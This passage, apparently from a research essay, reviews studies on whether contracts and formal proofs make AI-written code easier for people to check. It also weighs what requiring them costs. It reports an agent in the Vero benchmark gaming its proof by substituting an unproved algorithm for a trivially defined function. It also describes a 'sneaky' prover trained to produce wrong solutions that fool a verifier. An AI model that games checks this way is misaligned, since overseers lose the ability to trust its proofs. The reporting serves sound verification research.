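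The comments raised accuracy on all but two questions, where it stayed the same. People with comments also took less time overall, and counting only correct answers, they were faster on six of the ten questions. On the question about the network, accuracy rose from 40% without comments to 100% with them. Guessing would have given 25%, which means few people could work out the answer from the code alone. The time on that question rose from 82 to 96 seconds, probably because there was more to read.

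However, Wu and colleagues built each question around one verified fact, so the comments contained the information people needed. They also planted no bugs. The study therefore measures how well people find and use a true statement about a program, whereas a reviewer has to notice errors that no comment mentions.

The comments also guarantee less than a reader might think. Before checking a program, Viverra limits each loop to five iterations. One test program sorts up to 100 numbers. If it had a bug that appeared only with longer lists, Viverra could still present as fact the comment that the result is in order.

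That sorting program shows another risk. It was supposed to count its swaps correctly, but the assertion for this requirement only compares two variables immediately after the program has copied one into the other, so it would pass even if the count were wrong. A reviewer who saw it pass might well stop checking the count.

### Spotting an assertion that is wrong

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people notice mistakes in postconditions written by older OpenAI models. Half of the postconditions were wrong. The participants were 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. They read short functions, assumed that the code was right, and judged whether each postcondition described it correctly.

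| Postcondition | Judged correctly | Average time when the judgement was right | Average time when it was mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Wrong | 49.0% | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

The participants did no better than chance on the incorrect postconditions. They were about as confident in their mistaken judgements as in their correct ones, and more experienced programmers did not do measurably better.

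One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. The wrong postcondition required the output to keep repeats from the first list, so [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would have to give [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Explanations in ordinary English did not make people more accurate, and accurate explanations raised the average time from 94 to 114 seconds. When an explanation left out part of the postcondition, people were less accurate than with an exact one and more confident than with none. This doesn't contradict the Viverra study, where every comment described an assertion that had passed its check. True statements seem to help people understand code, but people seem to be poor at judging whether a statement is true.

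Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 contracts, 100 of which are wrong, and a reviewer judges them as well as these participants did. In roughly 29 hours, the reviewer would approve about 665 of the correct contracts and 51 of the wrong ones, and send back 235 correct ones. About 7% of the approved contracts would be wrong, compared with 10% at the start. Reviewers who know the project and can run tests would probably do better, but the result is still a reason to have people read a few important contracts slowly rather than approve hundreds.

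Careful experts can find errors in specifications. In *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers compared 300 formal problems with their descriptions and recorded an error only when a test case exposed it. This review found confirmed errors in 21 problems, and an attempted proof led to a confirmed error in one more. Farchi found the missing ownership condition in the bank's contract by reading it. But neither case shows how many errors the reader missed.

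The demand for a test case may be important. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten developers to think aloud as they judged postconditions. When these developers used an example that broke a postcondition, they were usually confirming a suspicion they already had. Requiring reviewers to search for such an example before approving a contract might catch more errors, but it would also take longer.

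Asking people whether they like a specification is much less informative. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated 70 function-specification pairs and gave the tool's specifications good marks for clarity and accuracy. These marks don't show that the students would have noticed a wrong specification, since participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues were confident even when they were mistaken.

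### Reviewing against a frozen contract

Contracts can also limit what reviewers comment on. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes zerodep, a collection of 44 Python modules that language models helped to write. Each module replaces a popular library and uses only what comes with Python. A developer writes each module's contract and freezes it before a model generates the code.

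At first, reviewers saw the code changes without a frozen contract and often proposed new behaviour nobody had asked for. Some of these changes made the modules less compatible with the libraries they were meant to replace. Ding and Stevens then required every finding to concern a clause of the contract or the quality of the code.

| Result for matched modules | Before the rule | After the rule |
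|---|---|---|
| Findings per module | 19–34 | 4–5 |
| Findings per module that blocked approval | 7 | 0–1 |
| Change in compatibility after review | −5.5 percentage points | 0 |

The reviewers appear to have been models, because the developer reviews the work in a separate, later step. The figures therefore don't measure human review time, although a developer will probably need less time to settle five findings than thirty.

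The drop in findings also doesn't show that the code had fewer errors. The new rule barred reviewers from suggesting changes in behaviour, so findings would have fallen even if the code had stayed the same. Some earlier suggestions did harm, including the loss of compatibility, so avoiding them was a real gain. But Ding and Stevens did not count the errors that reviewers missed under either system.

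The reviewers raised no concerns about the contracts in these runs. But in a separate test of the project's modules, the contracts for 33 of 40 did not specify the names that human-written tests expected. A file-locking module passed none of its 13 tests even though it met its contract. Reviewers who check code only against a contract are unlikely to notice such gaps.

The contracts in *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) cover whole tasks rather than functions, and state which files an AI agent may change and what evidence it has to return. Schmalbach had Claude models carry out ten small tasks, some with an ordinary request and some with such a contract, for 64 runs in total. Three model reviewers then scored each result without knowing which kind of instructions the agent had received.

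In Schmalbach's study, the average score for evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5 with contracts. However, all 64 results passed hidden tests, so the study could not show whether contracts help reviewers find faulty work. The agents' reports also more than doubled in length, so they might take a human longer to read. Schmalbach did not measure review time, because the minutes a model takes mean little. Schmalbach considers repeating the study with human reviewers the most important next step.

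### Whether review time grows in proportion

No recent study seems to have timed people reviewing work of different sizes, with and without contracts, to test whether contracts keep review time proportional to the size of the work. Some research simply assumes that review time grows in proportion to the size of the work. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), for example, divides review time by thousands of lines changed to compare large changes with small ones.

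The nearest evidence comes from a system that translates AI-written Python into precise English and asks the user about passages that may not match the request. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted the questions it asked on short general tasks and on longer finance tasks. Dividing questions per task by questions per line gives the programs' approximate length.

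| Model and tasks | Approximate lines | Questions per task | Questions per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, short | 39 | 8.8 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.4, long | 326 | 86.1 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, short | 29 | 2.9 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, long | 219 | 11.6 | 0.053 |

With GPT-5.4, programs about eight times as long led to about ten times as many questions. With DeepSeek, programs over seven times as long led to only four times as many. Fewer questions may not be better, because Yuan and colleagues think GPT-5.4's extra questions uncovered more mismatches. The long tasks also differed from the short ones in needing specialist knowledge of finance. The question counts don't measure how long people take to answer.

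Yuan and colleagues timed eight people, half of them programmers, on eight tasks. Their system slowed people down on short tasks, but on longer ones it generally offered a better balance of time and correctness than three other methods. This fits the view that structured review helps only on tasks above a certain size, but only two people tried each method on each task.

A direct experiment could use programs of 4, 16 and 64 modules, with about 50 lines in each module. At 300 lines an hour, reading the code once would take 40 minutes for the smallest program and nearly 11 hours for the largest. Every program would come in three versions:

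- code without contracts
- code with contracts that nobody has verified
- verified code, for which people read only the contracts, the top-level specification and the list of assumptions.

The researchers would plant the same faults in each version, including some that a verifier can't catch, such as the one-euro fee that an AI system wrote into both the code and the contract of `transfer`. Each reviewer would work on several unfamiliar programs, with the version varying from program to program, so that differences in reading speed didn't distort the comparison. The researchers would record the time to a decision, the faults found by the reviewer or the verifier, and the false alarms.

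Going from 16 to 64 modules would make the review four times as long if review time grows in proportion to the number of modules, and sixteen times as long if it grows with the square of that number. A fourfold increase would support the case for contracts only if reviewers still found about the same share of faults, since they can always save time by skimming.

The researchers could then change the body of one module, keep its contract the same, and ask for a second review. If contracts make review local, the second review should take about as long for the program with 64 modules as for the one with four.

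## What do AI systems lose when they must supply contracts?

An AI system that must supply contracts may lose some success rate, speed or quality. Some people consider this loss too large, because a system that writes a working program often can't prove that the program meets a contract. Others accept this but expect the loss to shrink quickly as models improve. Dijkstra's argument about human programmers suggests a third view, that contracts make up for part of the loss because they guide the design.

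To measure the loss directly, researchers would give one AI system the same tasks and a similar budget with and without the contract requirement. Few studies do this. Benchmarks of verified code usually require a proof for every task, so a low score shows that the work is hard, but not how well the same system would have done without the proof.

### Early failures with several functions

In 2025, models were reasonably good at helping a verifier with one function. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model has to restore the loop invariants and assertions that were removed from Dafny programs. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of about 68% on this task. The paper also introduces DafnyComp, a benchmark of programs that chain two to five functions, with each function's output becoming the next one's input. Models get the code without its contracts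 and have to restore them so that Dafny accepts the whole program.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded with 7% of the 300 programs when it had eight attempts at each. In the conference version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave only 2% as the best result for the chains. They also added 100 programs with branching call graphs, which were no easier. The most common problem in the 2025 analysis was a small omission in one contract that left the next function's precondition unprovable. (VERDICT's agents repair such gaps by asking each other for stronger guarantees.)

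The two benchmarks removed different things, so the drop from 68% to 7% or 2% doesn't isolate the difficulty of connecting functions. A missing precondition may be harder to restore than a missing loop invariant, even in a single function. Neither benchmark had a version without contracts, and the models are now well over a year old.

### Vero and whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 43 software repositories translated into Lean. An agent received the data types, function signatures and an average of 63 specifications per repository. It had 90 minutes to write the functions and prove that they met every specification.

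GPT-5.5, at extra high reasoning effort, completed 27 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of all the specifications. If each proof had independently had that chance of success, GPT-5.5 would probably have completed at most one repository. It completed more because its failures were concentrated in a few places.

In one repository, a digital piggy bank for a blockchain, 17 of the 23 specifications concern a single operation, such as the rule that nobody can insert a negative amount. The other six concern every state that the piggy bank could reach through any series of operations. All four agent configurations proved the 17 and failed to prove the six. To prove those six, an agent has to find an invariant that every operation preserves, which it can't do by examining one operation alone.

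Agents that completed a repository built a library of such shared facts. Lemmas they invented typically made up almost three quarters of the proof text, and in 80 of the 82 complete solutions, at least one lemma was used to prove several specifications. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to show that a batch of deposits has the same effect as the same deposits made one at a time. Direct induction fails, so it proved a stronger statement that combined five facts about every intermediate state.

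Specifications that called the same function more than once failed about 12 percentage points more often than others, and those that used a definition from the benchmark failed about 15 points more often. Referring to another module made little difference, so module boundaries were not the main obstacle. That is fairly good news for modular work, although someone still has to discover the facts that several modules need. Some agents also ran out of time, and Opus 4.8 never attempted most of the specifications it left unproved.

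Some specifications were wrong. During development, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal disproof showing that no program meets a specification, that two specifications contradict each other, or that the reference program breaks one. This exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories, and the researchers repaired all of them before the final tests. For example, two specifications for a decoder had passed human review even though one required the function to accept the character "=" and the other required it to reject a range of characters that included "=".

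A benchmark without this option would count such cases as failures of the AI system and so overstate the loss. Such cases may be common. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code, Achieving New State-of-the-Art of 96.8% on Code Verification* reports that on Verina, another Lean benchmark, the company's AI system proved 160 of 189 specifications correct and 23 false.

Vero's grader also rejected 368 results because their proofs relied on axioms outside Lean's standard three. Ye and colleagues class these results as cheating, which seems harsh for many of them. For example, GPT-5.5 had a compiled program try all 58 possible digits to prove that encoding and then decoding a digit returns the same digit. The claim is true, but the proof depends on the compiler as well as Lean's small proof checker.

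A more serious case arose while Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark. An agent had to write a function that finds the lowest-weight path through a network. It defined the function as returning whatever weight is correct under the specification, which made the proof trivial, and then attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run instead. The algorithm gave the right answers on 20,440 test networks, but the proof did not cover it. The grader now rejects any program that uses the Lean feature that allows this substitution. Anyone who required contracts from AI systems would need a similar rule, because neither the tests nor the proof checker would reveal the substitution.

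### Proofs of statements that already exist

AI systems do much better when someone else has already decided what to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) describe Aria, which proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs. The researchers removed the experts' proofs but kept the lemma statements, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote new proofs. When a proof failed, the proof checker Coq returned the failed step and the remaining goal. Aria could retry each lemma up to 30 times, but 79% needed no retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time. Aria also proved 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, including the locks that protect shared data.

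Opus 4.7 proved everything in Iris, while its successor completed only eight of Vero's 43 repositories. The most likely explanation is that experts had already divided the Iris proofs into lemmas, so the agent didn't have to discover the shared facts. The agent also had far more time, and the hardest lemma alone took 4.7 hours.

Aria could also have drawn on memory of the original Iris proofs, which are public, but Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from them, except for trivial one-line proofs. Aria also proved 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean. The Lean version divides the same mathematics into more and smaller lemmas than the Coq version, which has 49. Aria proved 90% of the Lean lemmas on its first attempt, compared with 76% of the Coq ones, and took less time per lemma. The total time was almost the same, so smaller lemmas made failures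 rarer but didn't reduce the work much.

VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-competition problems in Rust, comes closest to directly measuring what AI systems lose when they must supply contracts. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original results for GPT-5.5, which had one attempt at each task.

| What GPT-5.5 received | What it had to write | Success rate |
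|---|---|---|
| Description | Program | 92.2% |
| Description | Specification | 48.3% |
| Specification and program | Proof | 14.0% |
| Description | Specification, program and proof | 5.3% |

The first and last rows use the same model and the same problems, so the drop from 92.2% to 5.3% is a loss of capability. But that loss was measured under harsh conditions. The model had to get three things right at once without seeing any error messages from the verifier, which is not how people use verifiers.

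A newer model did far better at the proofs under better conditions. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for a company that develops verifiers, translated the programs and specifications into Lean and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5, with feedback from Lean after each attempt. It proved all 1,325 theorems from the 1,007 problems. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole set cost $1,792. A second run reduced the recorded cost by 64% by having the cheaper GPT-6 Luna try each theorem first and giving Opus 5.5 only the ones it couldn't prove.

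To separate the model's effect from the method's, they also gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, in the benchmark's original format. It proved 18 of the 50 (36%) on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The first-attempt rate is well above GPT-5.5's 14% on the full set, so more attempts can't explain all of the improvement. Opus 5.5 might have seen the published proofs in training, but this can't fully explain the other run, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

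The cost of proofs therefore seems to be falling fast, at least for short programs that come with a specification. Four AI systems have even reached 100% on formal proofs in mathematics, according to Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026). Larger software is starting to follow. Slides from Lean (2026) report that a general-purpose AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. (That theorem alone would also allow a "compressor" that leaves every file the same size.)

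Some kinds of proof are still hard for AI systems. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in which they had to convince a checking program that their answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average, including 16 of the 24 that used established tools such as Lean and Dafny. In eight of the 40 tasks that required several rounds of questions and answers, it found the right method but failed to give an acceptable proof. These eight cases illustrate the capability lost when a system must prove its answer, because it knew how to solve the problem and failed only to supply the evidence in the required form.

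Writing the specification may now be the harder part. Serbanuta and colleagues did not repeat that test with a newer model, and they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch. Miranda and colleagues score agents on VeriBench from 0 to 1, combining several results, including whether an agent's own theorems have proofs and match the reference theorems. Codex scored 0.42 and Claude Code 0.36, although faults in the references can lower these scores too.

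One solution is to let a person make the final decision about the contract. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) had Claude propose a contract for each of 37 complex algorithms. After a person approved a contract, a tool locked it and every definition it used, because an agent could otherwise weaken the contract by changing a definition. Claude then wrote the program and the proof under supervision.

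Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. One algorithm, which tests whether a network stays connected after the loss of any two points, took 14 days and almost 10,000 lines of Dafny. Another took 123 calendar days, including long periods when nobody was working on it. Claude could presumably have written most of these programs much sooner without proofs, so requiring proofs slows the work even when it doesn't cause failure.

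### Slower programs and longer proofs

An AI system can also meet the requirement by writing a worse program. One of Vero's repositories assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but needs a complicated proof. When agents had to prove that this program was correct, none proved more than 12 of the 19 specifications. When they could write their own program, three of the four agent configurations proved all 19, because their programs tried every possible assignment and kept the one with the lowest cost.

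That program is much easier to prove correct, since it does almost exactly what the specification describes. But ten workers can be assigned to ten jobs in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty workers to twenty jobs in about 2.4 billion billion, so the program would be useless for a large company even though it meets its contract.

Ye and colleagues found two more cases in which an agent replaced the reference algorithm with a simpler one. In both, the agent called Lean's own sorting function, for which the library already contains proofs. Many programmers would consider that good practice. Ye and colleagues checked only complete solutions for such substitutions, so there may be others. A contract that limits the number of steps would rule out the slow assignment program, but it would also make the proof harder again.

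The proofs also take far more text than the programs. GPT-5.5's typical solution in Vero had 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio was about 23 for seL4, where people wrote the proofs. Reviewers can skip these proofs, so the cost is mainly computing. Ye and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost $106 per completed repository, including the cost of the repositories it didn't complete. More than half of that total is estimated, because many runs stopped before recording their costs.

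Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, but Vero's agents mostly settled on a program early and spent the rest of their time on its proof. In one repository, Opus 4.8 needed to show that its function gave the same results as a reference function, and it left 16 files with attempts at the same lemma. It could have changed its function to match the reference, which would have made the lemma trivial. Agents that revised their programs more readily might get more of the benefit Dijkstra predicted.

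### The legibility tax

Training an AI system to produce work that is easy to check can also reduce its accuracy. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied this with grade-school maths problems. The model they first trained only to get the right answers was highly accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate.

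They then used a training game with two players, a large model called the prover and a smaller one called the verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover's earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

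The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool, which pushes the helpful prover towards clearer solutions. Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose errors grew more subtle.

The game also made the prover less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. Both models faced the same kind of problem, so in that experiment making answers checkable lowered accuracy by 20 points.

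Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained the first, a solver, only for correct answers. They then trained the second, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Because the translator is given a solution, it only has to explain it.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
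| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both aims | 22.3% |

In this test the tax almost disappeared. However, Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They also point out that the single model had no chance to reason before it wrote its solution, which might partly explain its low score.

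The same division of work could apply to programs, with one AI system writing code freely and another reorganising it into modules with contracts. This would be harder than in Kim and Lee's experiment, because a translated maths solution only has to keep one answer, while a translated program has to behave the same way for every input. The second system might also write the first system's mistakes into the contracts as requirements.

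### When contracts improve the result

Contracts can also make AI systems more successful. In *VERI-SURE*, Liu, Zhou and Jiang (2026) tested this on 209 hardware design tasks. Circuit descriptions often leave out details such as how many clock cycles an output should take to appear. In their system, Veri-Sure, one AI agent therefore first writes a contract specifying the circuit's inputs, outputs, timing and expected behaviour. Other agents use this contract to write the circuit, test it and repair any errors.

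Veri-Sure solved 93.3% of the tasks with the contract and 90.4% without it. The difference is six tasks, so it may be partly due to luck. Removing the tools that locate an error and limit repairs to the relevant part of the circuit had a larger effect, lowering the success rate by 11 percentage points.

The contracts contained errors in 12 of the 209 tasks. Veri-Sure still solved nine of those, and the other three failed with or without the contract. Veri-Sure's debugging agent relied on test results from a reference testbench, so a wrong contract didn't necessarily lead to a wrong circuit. Faulty contracts could do more damage in a project with no reliable tests.

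The SYSSPEC file system showed that contracts can bring larger gains when developers write them carefully, and zerodep's frozen contracts protected its modules from harmful changes. The AI system didn't have to prove anything in either project, so these results show the benefit of a contract as an instruction but don't account for the work of producing a proof.

The comparisons that hold the tasks fixed therefore give very different answers.

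| Comparison | Without the requirement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest: GPT-5.5 also writes a specification and a proof, in one attempt | 92.2% | 5.3% |
| Kirchner and colleagues' maths problems: training also rewards legibility | 80% | 60% |
| Kim and Lee's maths problems: a separate translator makes solutions checkable | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Veri-Sure: an agent writes an informal contract first | 90.4% | 93.3% |

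Only the VeriContest comparison requires a formal proof, so it is the closest to the proposal to require contracts from AI systems. Its results would probably also change the most with newer models. Opus 5.5's results suggest that the 5.3% would now be much higher if the model could respond to the verifier's errors. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with a current model that writes its own specifications and has the same budget for programs with and without proofs.
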